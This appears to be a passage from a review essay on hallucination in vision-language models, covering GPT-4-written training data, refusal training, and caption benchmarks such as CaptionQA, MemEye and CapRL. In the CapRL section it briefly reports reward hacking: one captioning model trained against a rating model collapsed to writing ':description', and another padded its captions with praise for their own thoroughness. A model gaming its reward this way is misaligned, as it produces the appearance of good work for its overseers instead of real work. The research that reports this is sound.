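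Zhai and colleagues tested their explanation by changing how much detail the encoder received. In one version of LLaVA, raising the image resolution from 112 to 336 pixels a side cut the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 79% to 64%, while the descriptions stayed about the same length. The share also rose with more GPT-4-written training data, from 72% after 80,000 examples to 82% after 158,000, but the descriptions grew from 92 to 110 words, which gave the second model more opportunities for error.

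The resolution experiment shows that poor visual perception contributes to the fault. It is plausible that the model fills the gap with word associations from its training, but this remains a conjecture because neither team traced an individual false statement back to the training examples that led to it.

### The case that the data worked anyway

LLaVA reached 85.1% of text-only GPT-4's score on the original paper's own test, which could suggest that the model was good despite these errors. But the judge was also a text-only GPT-4, which could check answers only against other text.

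The follow-up, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is more convincing. The training data for LLaVA-1.5 kept all 158,000 examples, and the new model set the best results on 11 benchmarks. One of the tests was POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. On its hardest set, where the absent objects are ones that often accompany those in the picture, the smaller model's score rose from 70.1 to 84.2 out of 100, so GPT-4's errors had not prevented a large improvement.

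However, the GPT-4 examples were now less than a quarter of the training data. Liu and colleagues had added, among other things, questions that people had answered while looking at the photographs. Adding just one such set, VQAv2, raised the score on MME, another yes/no test, from 809.6 to 1,197.0. The original LLaVA had tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a lack of them in its training data. The results show that flawed conversations do little harm to yes/no answers when enough reliable answers accompany them. But Zhai and colleagues found that models with good POPE scores still invented objects in long descriptions.

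Liu and colleagues also argue that a model may be "robust to *a few* such errors" but learns to hallucinate when too much of its training text contains details it can't see. They report that false details in descriptions fell significantly at higher resolution, which agrees with Zhai and colleagues. On POPE, however, the high-resolution version of LLaVA-1.5 gained half a point at most.

Guessing without the picture can raise a test score. The first LLaVA paper includes a science test question about whether a rocking chair is made of wood or silk. LLaVA, which had the picture, answered silk, giving as its reason that the back and seat were made of silk. Text-only GPT-4 correctly answered wood because rocking chairs usually are wooden. Using GPT-4 to settle such disagreements gave a score of 92.53%, the best result then known on that test.

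### A writer restricted to the caption

*Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAP2QA, a method that forbids the model writing the conversations from adding to the captions. CAP2QA gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 human-written captions from COCO. As in LLaVA, the model sees only text, but CAP2QA replaces LLaVA's rule about the image with one about the text: "Any content should be included by the given context". The model must avoid questions the caption doesn't answer, leave out comments and explanations, and not give away the answer in the question.

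A filter then removes pairs with unsuitable wording, such as an answer that ends "according to the caption", so that the text reads as if the model writing the pairs had seen the image. If no pairs remain, the program tries again. The filter doesn't check whether the caption supports the answer, so the method relies on the model following the prompt. It produced 873,631 question-answer pairs about 122,906 images.

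To compare the two datasets, Cha and colleagues trained copies of the same small vision-language model on each and asked them, "What objects are in the image?" Copies trained on LLaVA's data named at least one absent object in 76% of their answers, compared with 9% for those trained on CAP2QA.

Answer length complicates the comparison, because answers average 60.7 words in LLaVA's data and 5.4 in CAP2QA. If each object named had a 9% chance of being absent from the picture, an answer naming one object would contain an error 9% of the time, and an answer naming 15 would contain at least one error 76% of the time. But length can't be the whole explanation. A model that named 15 objects and was right about most of them would have found much of what was in the picture, whereas the LLaVA-trained model found 21% of the objects and the CAP2QA-trained model found 32%.

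### Training a model to say "I don't know"

When the writer is restricted to answerable questions, the trained model never sees an example of declining to answer. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024) set out to supply such examples in a second paper with the same main title, subtitled *Know What You Don't Know*. They searched VQAv2 for questions to which at least one person had given an answer such as "unknown", "not sure" or "none", and found 13,807 for training and 6,624 for testing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, again without the images, turned people's answers into sentences such as "I don't know if the bird is female."

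They tested LLaVA-1.5 trained on its original data, on that data plus CAP2QA, and on both plus the new examples. The last column shows how often each version answered "yes" on POPE's hardest set, where "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions.

| Training data | "Don't know" when expected (%) | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) | "Yes" on POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.73 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 55.7 |
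| With CAP2QA | 0.38 | 73.6 | 62.4 | 59.2 |
| With "I don't know" examples too | 83.67 | 69.5 | 73.6 | 39.9 |

CAP2QA helped the small model but not LLaVA-1.5, which became even less likely to decline to answer and did slightly worse on the other tests. The "I don't know" examples had a very large effect, but part of it may be a general tendency to avoid definite answers, since VQAv2 accuracy fell and the model answered "yes" too rarely on POPE.

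The test also rewards some doubtful refusals. If even one person dissented, the expected reply is "I don't know", even if most of the others agreed on an answer. The scoring also accepts any reply that contains a word from a fixed list. The list includes "none", which can be a definite answer to a question such as what is on a table.

LLaVA-1.5 could decline without this training if told to. On VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, Liu and colleagues added an instruction to reply "Unanswerable" when the information was insufficient. Correct refusals rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. The tests differ, but the model seems to have already been able to decline, and it rarely did so unprompted.

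### Questions about things that are not there

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addressed models' habit of saying "yes". Its training set, LRV-Instruction, contains more than 400,000 examples that text-only GPT-4 wrote from fuller descriptions, which covered about 21 regions of each picture. The researchers limited answers to 30 words to leave less room for invention. They also had GPT-4 write misleading questions and instructions, to which the correct response was to point out the error. Some mentioned objects or activities that weren't there, some gave real objects the wrong attributes, and some altered facts such as names or dates.

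Training mPLUG-Owl on LRV-Instruction instead of LLaVA's data raised its accuracy on POPE from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 60% to 65% on the hardest set. The model had therefore learned to reject unlikely objects much better than likely ones, which are what a model adds when it guesses.

Accuracy depended heavily on the mix of training examples. A model trained only on ordinary examples got fewer than 10% of the misleading ones right, and one trained only on misleading examples got 10% of the ordinary ones right. Training on one kind alone had mostly taught the model which answer to give by default. An equal mix gave 92% accuracy on the ordinary examples and over 80% on the misleading ones.

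GPT-4 could not see the images, so to write a question about an absent object, it had to treat anything the description omitted as absent. Liu and colleagues note with approval that the objects it invented were plausible, such as birds in the sky, but plausible objects are also the most likely to be in the photograph but missing from the description. Ten people checked 500 examples of all kinds against the images and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

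*THRONE* (2024) uses COCO's human labels instead of GPT-4 for this step. It adds a list of present and absent objects to each of LLaVA's examples, favouring absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. This reduced the number of false objects in free-form descriptions and left POPE scores about the same.

### A writer that can see

By late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V could take images, so researchers no longer had to rely on a text-only model to write training conversations. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) point to wrong answers about colour and location in LLaVA's data, which they attribute to GPT-4 not being able to see the images. They gave GPT-4V 110,000 photographs with their object boxes, and it wrote 220,000 examples, half conversations and half descriptions. The new dataset, LVIS-Instruct4V, used more words for colour, position, number and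 size than LLaVA's did.

When they substituted it for LLaVA's examples in the larger LLaVA-1.5, scores on two tests of open-ended answers rose from 70.7 to 76.7 and from 35.4 to 40.2. The POPE score fell from 85.9 to 85.3, and in the smaller model from 85.9 to 84.0. Training on examples from a writer that could see the pictures thus improved the model's open-ended answers but did not reduce its errors about which objects were present.

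POPE may be the wrong test for this, since its questions don't cover colours or positions, where a writer that can see the image should help most. But we would also expect this result from Zhai and colleagues' explanation. GPT-4V based its answers on the image, but it could see details that LLaVA-1.5's encoder could not, and LLaVA-1.5 has to guess any such detail in a training answer.

### Training data in 2025 and 2026

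*See Different, Think Better* (2025) introduced another dataset to reduce hallucination, built around varied versions of images. Further training on it made LLaVA-1.5 less likely to add objects that usually go together, such as cups, spoons and knives on a table. The gains levelled off as the number of images rose towards 2,000. LLaVA-1.5 had been trained on the original 158,000 examples, so research in 2025 was still starting from a model trained partly on GPT-4's guesses from 2023.

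*Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) lists better data as one method that works but objects to the cost of collecting it and training on it. It also notes that later work identified low image resolution as a main cause of errors about small objects, which is consistent with Zhai and colleagues.

It is unclear how often text-only models are still used to write training conversations. They are no longer needed for this, because models that accept images are now easy to obtain. Some work on photographs still uses text-only models, though, including Saha and colleagues' system of October 2026, which relies on notes from one.

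## CaptionQA: a test in which the reader may decline (2025)

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an image's usefulness survives in a caption by having a text-only reader answer questions about images from captions alone. Alongside the proposed answers, the reader could choose "Cannot answer from the caption." PICa's prompt gave GPT-3 no such option, and the prompt behind LLaVA's conversations steered GPT-4 away from questions it would have had to decline.

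The benchmark has 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. The images are everyday photographs, document pages, screenshots of online shops, and scenes in which a robot might have to act. For each of these four domains, Yang and colleagues worked with experts to list the information someone might need from an image, such as an object's colour or a table's headers. Three OpenAI models wrote questions about each item on the list. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the questions from the images, and people fixed or discarded any question on which the two models disagreed with each other or with the recorded answer.

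Twenty-four vision-language models captioned every image under four prompts. A request for a very short caption produced 22 words on average, and "Describe this image in detail" produced 356. The reader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, tried to answer every question about an image from each caption. It could decline to answer, except on yes/no questions, where it had to guess if the caption didn't help.

### Questions with an empty caption

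Yang and colleagues compared four language models before choosing a reader. In one comparison, they gave each model the questions with an empty caption, so a faithful reader should almost always decline. Qwen2.5-72B declined 92.61% of the time and picked an answer to the other 7% or so of the questions with no evidence. GPT-5 did slightly better, but Qwen was about a hundred times faster.

This is the most direct measure of the fault so far, because there is no caption and so nobody has to judge whether it supports an answer. PICa's blind baseline showed what GPT-3 could guess, but it didn't show whether GPT-3 would have declined to answer if given the option.

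The figure looks low compared with Llama-3.3-70B's 33% in Zhang and colleagues' removal test. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap, since an empty caption is harder to overlook than a single fact missing from a passage. CaptionQA also lists declining as an answer option, so the reader doesn't have to produce that response unprompted.

Another reason is that Yang and colleagues had already removed many of the questions that a reader could guess. They had the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, answer each question ten times without the image or a caption, with the options in a new order each time and no option to decline. They discarded any question it answered correctly more often than a limit set slightly above chance.

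The filter makes the benchmark a better test of captions, but it also means the 7% comes from questions on which Qwen's stored knowledge had already proved little help. With unfiltered questions from real users, the reader would more often have a plausible answer ready and would probably decline less, so 7% is best read as a low estimate.

The filter also kept some questions that a reader could answer, rightly or wrongly, from stored knowledge. It removed only questions that Qwen guessed *correctly*, so a question stayed in if stored knowledge pointed firmly to a wrong option, such as "yellow" for an unripe banana. Other questions could stay in by chance, because Qwen had only ten tries at each. If the limit were three right answers out of ten, for example, a question that Qwen could guess 40% of the time would have a 38% chance of staying in. The filter also tested only Qwen's knowledge,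 and a different reader might be able to guess questions that Qwen could not.

### What a guess is worth

For each question, a caption earns

- 1 if the reader answers correctly,
- 0 if it answers wrongly,
- 1/K + 0.05 if it declines,

where K is the number of proposed answers. With four options, declining earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that a random choice earns on average. Yang and colleagues intended this to favour a caption that leaves something out over one that misleads the reader.

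If the reader's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average. This is more than declining scores when p is above 0.30 with four options, 0.38 with three or 0.55 with two, so a reader who leans even slightly towards one of four answers does better on average by guessing.

Suppose a caption reads, "A man rides a motorcycle along a motorway", and the question is what he has on his head: a helmet, a cap, a woolly hat or nothing. The caption doesn't say. If such riders wear helmets 80% of the time, a reader that guesses "helmet" scores 0.80 on average, while a reader that declines, as a faithful one should, scores 0.30. The filter would probably have kept this question, because Qwen answered without captions and would not have known about the motorcycle. As with the umbrella in the first section, the description prompts the guess without supporting it. The filter and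 the extra 0.05 discourage guesses made from the question alone, but do little to discourage this kind. Many tests give no credit for declining and so favour guessing even more.

However, CaptionQA's score ranks the models that write the captions, not the reader, Qwen, which is the same for all of them. Nobody trained Qwen to maximise the score, so the scoring rule gives it no reason to guess, but any guessing it does can still affect the ranking. For example, suppose one set of captions contains the answers to 90% of four-option questions and another contains the answers to 70%, and the reader is always right when the caption contains the answer. If the reader declines the rest, the captions score 93 and 79. If it guesses the rest and is right 45% of the time, they score 94.5 and 83.5. Guessing raises both scores but narrows the gap from 14 points to 11, which favours the captions that leave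 more out.

Effects of this size would matter near the top of the ranking. With the "in detail" prompt, GPT-5's captions scored 90.3 and those of the best open model, Qwen3-VL, scored 87.0.

Because declining earns credit, even captions that support few correct answers can score well above zero. Short captions of documents written by Mistral Small, another open model, scored 30.8. The reader answered only 2.3% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of that score came from declining.

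### Short captions, long captions and two denominators

With short captions, the reader declined 74.2% of questions about spatial relations in everyday photographs, 73.7% of questions about fine perceptual details in the robot scenes, and 72.1% of questions about text in shop images. Yang and colleagues call this "correct QA behavior", since answering would have required guessing. These results also show that a large model can decline many questions when the test offers the choice.

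Replacing short captions with detailed ones raised accuracy by an average of 33.8 points across the benchmark's 25 question categories. Lengthening the captions further, to about 510 words, added only 0.35 points. A fourth prompt listed every aspect the caption should cover and produced the longest captions, at about 650 words, but average accuracy was 10.8 points lower than with the 510-word captions. In the example Yang and colleagues print, GPT-5 filled in the list like a form and gave much less information.

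For questions about whether an object was present in an everyday photograph, accuracy was about 27 points higher with the 510-word captions than with the short ones, while the decline rate was only 5 points lower. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the longer captions corrected errors. But many of these were yes/no questions, such as "Is there a street sign present in the image?", which the reader couldn't decline. It may have had to guess when the caption was short and found the answer when the caption was longer.

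The yes/no questions also complicate the accuracy and decline rate published for each set of captions. For GPT-5's short captions of everyday photographs, these are 41.6% and 64.6%, which add up to more than 100%. This is probably because the accuracy covers all questions, while the decline rate covers only those that the reader could decline. Subtracting both figures from 100% therefore doesn't give the share of wrong answers.

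The score equals the accuracy plus the credit for declining, so the true shares can be estimated from it. GPT-5's short captions scored 55.65 with an accuracy of 41.62%, so declining contributed 14.03 points. At 0.30 per declined question, the reader declined about 47% of all questions and got the remaining 12% wrong. The last two columns below come from the same calculation, which assumes that every declined question has four options, as most do.

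| Captions | Accuracy (%) | Published decline rate (%) | Declined, of all questions (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short, photographs | 41.6 | 64.6 | 47 | 12 |
| GPT-5, detailed, photographs | 86.7 | 9.7 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5, short, documents | 25.8 | 66.0 | 64 | 11 |
| GPT-5, detailed, documents | 90.1 | 2.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Mistral Small, short, documents | 2.3 | 98.8 | 95 | 3 |
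| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed, robot scenes | 57.1 | 35.8 | 34 | 9 |

For the photographs, the wrong answers given with short captions are weak evidence of how willing the reader was to guess. Close to 30% of the photograph questions had yes/no answers, and guessing those by coin toss would produce more errors than the reader made.

The documents are more informative, because only about 4% of their questions had yes/no answers. With GPT-5's short captions, the reader got about 11% of all document questions wrong, so it must have answered at least about 6% wrongly when it could have declined. With Mistral Small's captions, which gave it almost no information, that share was at most about 1%. Some of the errors with GPT-5's captions may have come from mistakes in the captions or from misreading them. But the difference is what one would expect if a partly informative caption suggests answers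 it doesn't contain, which a test with empty captions can't detect.

### The gap between image and caption

Yang and colleagues also had some of the captioning models answer the questions directly from the images. GPT-5 answered about 98% of them correctly, but accuracy was 9.2 points lower when Qwen answered from GPT-5's captions. Accuracy fell by 16.4 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest drop among the three proprietary models, and by 32.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open successor of LLaVA. Claude and LLaVA-OneVision were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images but 17.2 points apart when Qwen answered from their captions, so a model that can find a detail when asked about it won't necessarily mention it in a caption.

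The losses were smallest for the shop images, about 5 points for GPT-5, and largest for the robot scenes, where GPT-5 lost 13.8 points and LLaVA-OneVision 41.8. The captions may not explain all of the losses, since the model answering the questions changed along with the evidence.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the loss by saying it could turn about one in six correct decisions into errors. For Claude, most of the loss seems to have come from declined questions. Claude was right on about 86% of the robot-scene questions when it saw the images, so at most about 14% of its answers were wrong. With its captions, the reader got only about 9% wrong but declined 34%. An application could check the image again after a declined question, but it would have no reason to do so after a confident wrong answer. GPT-5's captions led to fewer declined questions, but wrong answers increased. For everyday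 photographs, they rose from about 2% with the images to about 6% with the captions.

### Does a correct guess make a caption useful?

Some of the reader's correct answers must have been guesses. Yang and colleagues accept this and count them as successes, while wrong guesses lower the caption's score. In their view, the caption and the reader form a single system, and its users care whether the final decision is right. If a reader fills a gap in the caption from general knowledge and answers correctly, they reason that the caption was good enough for that reader.

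This is reasonable for some uses. A shop that sorts products by their captions doesn't need every running shoe's caption to mention the rubber sole, and it can accept an occasional error to keep the text short.

The argument is weaker when someone has to trace an answer back to evidence. Yang and colleagues give "Is the document signed?" as an example of a practical question. If nine contracts in ten are signed, a reader that always says yes will be right 90% of the time but will miss every unsigned contract, which is what the check is meant to find. Because this is a yes/no question, CaptionQA also would not let the reader decline if the caption didn't mention a signature.

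When Yang and colleagues chose the reader, they counted any answer to an empty caption as a failure of faithfulness, even if it was correct. In the benchmark itself, however, a correct guess by the reader raises the captioning model's score. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but the score therefore can't show what share of the correct answers the captions supported.

The score also depends on the reader, because one with more general knowledge could guess more of what a caption leaves out and give the same caption a higher score. Yang and colleagues suggest that users rerun the test with the reader they plan to deploy. This would make the score more relevant to them, but it still wouldn't separate answers supported by the caption from guesses.

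### Captions in place of images in 2026

Some systems still store captions instead of images. Many of these systems are memories for *agents*, programs in which a model carries out tasks or holds conversations over many sessions. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent Multimodal Memory Reasoning* that text is easier to compress, search and update over a long history, but warn that converting an image to text can lose exact colours, counts, spatial relations and the differences between similar objects. A user may ask about such a detail months later, when the agent has only the caption.

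Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *MemEye*, measured this loss with 371 questions about images from long conversations. In one version of the test, a detailed caption by GPT-5.2 replaced each image. To separate the loss of detail from failures to find the right memory, they gave the answering model, GPT-5.4-mini, the relevant parts of the conversation directly. Another model then graded its free-form answers, with these average scores out of 100:

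| What the answer depends on | With captions | With images |
|---|---|---|
| The scene as a whole | 65.3 | 77.6 |
| One region of the image | 26.2 | 52.4 |
| Which of several similar people or objects it is | 35.8 | 62.2 |
| Fine detail, such as an exact colour or small text | 33.5 | 63.2 |

The captions worked fairly well for questions such as what the background of a cartoon scene looked like, but poorly for questions such as the number on a museum tag. This is partly because Guo and colleagues revised or removed questions that two models could reliably answer from a caption giving only the type of image, such as "a room photo". As with CaptionQA, the remaining questions are better for finding where captions fail than for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use.

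Storing the images helped less when the memory system had to find the evidence itself. When the model received as much of the conversation as would fit, images raised the score on fine details by less than 4 points. One system scored slightly lower on fine details with images than with captions.

Better captions closed much of the gap between captions and images. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write new captions, two to three times as long, with a prompt that asked for text, exact colours, identities and positions. They tested these captions on 120 questions with a system that retrieves the ten most relevant exchanges. For questions about similar objects and fine details, the advantage of images fell from 19.4 points to 4.1. For scenes and regions, it disappeared. In CaptionQA, by contrast, captions became less useful when the prompt listed a whole taxonomy of things to cover, whereas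 Guo and colleagues asked for the kinds of detail that their questions were about. They also changed the captioning model, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement.

MemEye treats declining inconsistently. For written answers based on captions, it instructed the model to say that a missing detail was unavailable "rather than guessing". For multiple-choice questions, it instructed the model to make "the best grounded choice" and reply only with a letter. The grading rules for written answers give zero to a reply with no relevant information, the same as for a hallucination. A model that declined as instructed would presumably have scored zero, whereas CaptionQA would have given it 0.30.

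With the captioned conversation as context, the model averaged 56.7% on the multiple-choice questions and 42.8 out of 100 when it had to write its own answers to the same questions. Guessing probably accounts for some of the difference, but the options can also help a model recognise an answer it has evidence for.

*Mem-Gallery* (Bei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separately tested whether systems would decline questions that the earlier conversation didn't answer. It compared thirteen memory systems, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model to write the answers. The text-only systems received captions written by GPT-5.1. The best text-only system scored 62.3 overall, compared with 69.7 for the best system that kept images.

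The worst system overall, which kept only the most recent exchanges and scored 27.2, correctly declined every question that had no answer. A-Mem, the text-only system that scored 62.3, declined 92.4% of them, and MuRAG, the best system with images, declined 94.0%. Bei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a system that retrieves more also finds more related material that doesn't answer the question. The short document captions in CaptionQA suggest something similar. But the trade-off seems avoidable, since MemoryOS, another text-only system, scored 61.1 overall and declined 98.4% of the unanswerable questions.

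Ke and colleagues' own system keeps both text and images. Both improved its accuracy on Bei and colleagues' test, but the text helped more. With both, 63.5% of its answers were exactly correct, compared with 55.8% without the images and 32.8% without the text.

Researchers still use questions answered from captions to evaluate captioning models. In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that their model had the highest average score on such questions among the methods they compared. During its training, another model wrote a checklist for each image, and a grader decided which items each caption satisfied. The grader received the caption and the checklist but not the image, so it could detect a false detail only if the checklist covered it.

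## CapRL: rewarding a caption by what a text-only reader can answer (2025)

CaptionQA uses a text-only reader's answers to compare captioning models. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses such answers to train a captioning model. The model receives more reward when the reader can answer more questions from its caption. If the reader fills gaps in the caption from stored knowledge, its guesses affect what the captioning model learns to write.

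LLaVA learned to reproduce GPT-4's descriptions, including any guesses in them. CapRL has no reference description to copy and rewards any caption that helps the reader answer questions.

### How the training works

The captioning model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba. Training repeats four steps for each image:

1. The captioning model writes several different captions.
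2. A text-only reader, Qwen2.5-3B, answers multiple-choice questions about the image from each caption. The program draws the questions at random from those written for that image and shuffles the options each time.
3. The share of correct answers becomes the caption's reward.
4. The program compares the captions' rewards and adjusts the captioning model's weights so that better-than-average captions become more likely.

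If the reader gives N answers a₁, a₂ … from a caption c, the reward is

R(c) = (1/N) · Σ r(aₖ),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The size of the adjustment depends on the caption's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The captioning model receives only the image and the request "Please describe this image in detail." Unlike PromptCap, it is not given the question, so its caption has to cover whatever someone might ask. Perhaps for this reason, a single question per image gave most of the benefit, raising the average score on five tests from 40.6 to 48.0. Two or three questions raised it only to 48.5.

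Shuffling the options matters because language models tend to favour certain option letters. The average score was 47.3 with one answer per caption and 48.4 with four. This suggests that the reader guesses, since a favourite letter would hardly affect a reader that took every answer from the caption. Shuffling reduces the success of such guesses to chance, but it doesn't correct a preference for an option's wording, such as "white" over "green".

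### What a guess does to the reward

A simple version of the effect of guessing follows from Xing and colleagues' formula, though they do not calculate it. Suppose the reader always answers a question about a detail correctly when the caption states that detail, and answers correctly with probability g when the caption omits it. The caption's average reward on that question is 1 if it states the detail and g if it omits it, so stating the detail adds 1 − g.

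| If the caption omits the detail, the reader | Reward if stated | Average reward if omitted | Gain from stating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses correctly 80% of the time | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| picks one of four options at random | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| always declines | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that shrinks all the gains equally, so only their relative sizes matter. Here, the gain for a detail that the reader can guess only by chance is almost four times the gain for a typical one, so a captioning model with limited space would learn to favour the harder-to-guess details. The small gain for a typical detail is also more easily obscured by random differences in the reader's guesses.

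The average doesn't show how much the benefit of stating a detail varies between images. Suppose 80% of bedroom walls are white and the reader guesses white whenever the caption omits the colour. Stating the colour then adds nothing to the reward for a white bedroom and adds the full reward for a green one, an average of 0.2. The captioning model would learn to mention wall colours mainly when they are unusual. That works if every later reader makes the same guess, but a faithful reader asked about a white wall would find no answer in the caption.

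### The filter on the questions

Xing and colleagues use two safeguards against guessing. One is a filter on the questions, which a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote at a rate of five per image. The filter keeps a question q with answer a about an image I only if

M(q, I) = a and M(q) ≠ a,

where M is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that CapRL goes on to train. In other words, the model must answer correctly with the image and wrongly without it. About 75,000 images remained, each with at least one question.

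A single check of this kind would be unreliable, because a question the model could guess half the time would have a 50% chance of passing the check without the image. The appendix describes a stricter procedure. The model answers each question four times with the image and four times without, with the options reshuffled. The project's code repository, InternLM's *CapRL*, gives the thresholds as accuracy above 75% with the image and below 25% without it, which over four attempts means four right answers with the image and none without.

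If the attempts are independent, a question the model can guess half the time without the image now passes the check only 6% of the time. But a four-option question that it can only guess at random passes just 32% of the time, so the filter also discards many sound questions.

This may be why training on discarded questions worked almost as well as training on questions the filter had kept. Xing and colleagues compared 20,000 of each, and the discarded questions led to scores only 1.1 points lower on average. On a test about infographics, the model scored 40.2 before training, 58.9 after training on discarded questions and 60.2 after training on kept ones. Xing and colleagues also say that some discarded questions were barely guessable.

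The filter has other limits that more attempts would not remove. Like CaptionQA's filter, it tests only one model's knowledge and can't detect guesses that a caption prompts. It also removes questions about details too fine for the small model to see, because that model must answer correctly from the image.

The filter also doesn't restore the reward for ordinary details. If the model answers "white" for every bedroom wall, the filter drops the question for white bedrooms and keeps it for green ones. The reader's lucky guesses no longer distort the reward, but a caption gets no reward for saying that a wall is white.

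### The colours of a British flag

The other safeguard is the reader's prompt, which instructs it to answer strictly from the caption, ignore outside knowledge and assume nothing beyond what the caption "explicitly or implicitly states". The prompt includes two solved examples. In one, the caption mentions a black dog, and the answer to a question about the dog's colour is "Black". In the other, the caption describes a child waving a British flag at a parade, and the question is what colour the flag is. "Red, white, and blue" is an option, but the prompt gives the right answer as "Can not answer based on the caption".

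This is an odd example of an unsupported answer, because the flag would be red, white and blue in almost every photograph that fits the caption, except for a black-and-white photograph, a novelty flag or the like. The colours are therefore more like the wet pavement in the first section than the umbrella. One could also say that "British flag" implies them, since it names a particular design, much as "zebra" implies stripes. The prompt's permission to use what the caption implies would then allow the answer, but its ban on outside knowledge forbids it, and the example follows the ban.

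This strictness makes sense for training. As the table above shows, a reader that declines gives the captioning model the full reward for spelling out a detail, even one most people would take for granted. Xing and colleagues print a caption by the trained model that describes a couple on a bench in front of a Union Jack and, as one would expect, says twice that the flag is red, white and blue. They don't print the untrained model's caption for that photograph, so the repetition may not come from the training.

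The same strictness is harder to defend for scoring finished captions, because it would penalise a caption for omitting what nearly every reader knows.

The appendix presents this as the prompt "used in CapRL" for answering questions from captions. The reader does this task during training, so training almost certainly used the prompt. Evaluation may have used it too, since the paper gives no other prompt for this task. However, the paper doesn't confirm this, and a separately fine-tuned reader answered the evaluation questions.

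It is also unclear whether the reader could decline to answer during training. The prompt for writing questions asks for four options, and the paper doesn't mention adding a fifth for declining. Even if the reader could decline, it would earn no reward for doing so, because only correct answers count. CaptionQA, by contrast, gives partial credit for declining.

### A prompt that asks for guesses

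In *What Makes for Good Image Captions?*, Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) also judged captions by a text-only reader's answers, but gave the reader the opposite instruction, to "try your best to guess the answer" if the caption lacked the relevant information. Their program also started the reader's reply with "The most possible answer is:".

They tested several readers on questions from VQAv2 and also ran one of them, Meta's LLaMA2-7B, without captions. They scored the answers in two ways: by whether the wording matched the correct answer exactly, and by whether another model judged the meaning to be the same.

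| LLaMA2-7B | Exact match (%) | Same meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With a caption | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| Without a caption | 41.3 | 44.8 |

Without a caption, the model scored about two thirds as high as it did with one when answers were judged by meaning, and slightly more than two thirds when they were judged by exact wording. The comparison is approximate because the prompt without a caption was different, asking the model to infer the most likely answer to a question about an image. Still, a large part of the score would have been available without a caption.

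As in CaptionQA, guessing narrows the differences between captions' scores. Chen and colleagues used this kind of test to evaluate a method that merges captions of an image's quarters with a caption of the whole, and the method raised scores by 0.5 to 2.1 points. If the reader could guess about 40% of omitted details, a caption that supplied the answer to one more question in every hundred would gain only about 0.6 points. The captions may therefore have improved more than their scores did.

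Mixtral 8x7B, the largest reader Chen and colleagues tested, scored 64.9% by meaning, below the much smaller LLaMA2-13B at 69.1%. They found that it often replied "cannot determine" or "not sure", and called it over-conservative. Those replies went against their instruction, so the criticism is fair on their terms, but under CapRL's prompt the same replies would often have been right. A low score on this kind of test can therefore mean that a reader is faithful, and one would have to read its answers to find out.

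### Results and the Prism protocol

For their main evaluation, Xing and colleagues used Prism, a protocol that Qiao, Duan and colleagues introduced in 2024 to measure a vision-language model's perception separately from its reasoning. The model under test describes an image, and a fixed text-only model answers questions from the description. Across 11 benchmarks, training with CapRL raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score from 39.9 to 48.3, matching Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model about 24 times larger. The gain was 24.6 points on infographics but only 3.0 on MMMU, a test of college-level problems.

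Xing and colleagues also tried rewarding captions with a vision-language model's overall rating. One rating model gave short captions higher ratings, and the captioning model ended up writing only ":description". Another gave long captions higher ratings, and the captioning model filled its captions with praise for their own thoroughness. These two versions averaged 38.4 and 42.5.

Because Prism closely resembles CapRL's training, some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of test. The results also don't include a run with an empty caption, so we can't tell how much of the 48.3 came from the reader guessing. But every captioning model was tested with the same reader, so guessing alone can't explain the gain.

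A test without a text-only reader gives further support. Xing and colleagues used the trained model to write new captions for about a million images from an existing dataset, then trained another vision-language model on those captions. That model averaged 59.9 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 when trained on the original captions.

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended both the training and the Prism evaluation to video. Training raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer captioning model, from 41.2 to 47.5, while a 235-billion-parameter model scored 46.0. Much of the gain came on questions about when something happened, a topic the training questions also covered.

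Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, list CapRL among evaluation methods whose language bias can distort the results. They instead have an image generator draw a picture from the caption and a vision-language model answer questions about the picture. This still involves guessing, because the generator has to produce some colour for the bedroom walls even if the caption gives none, whereas a reader can decline to answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their score can mix the caption's quality with the behaviour of the generator and the judge.

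### When the captioning model guesses

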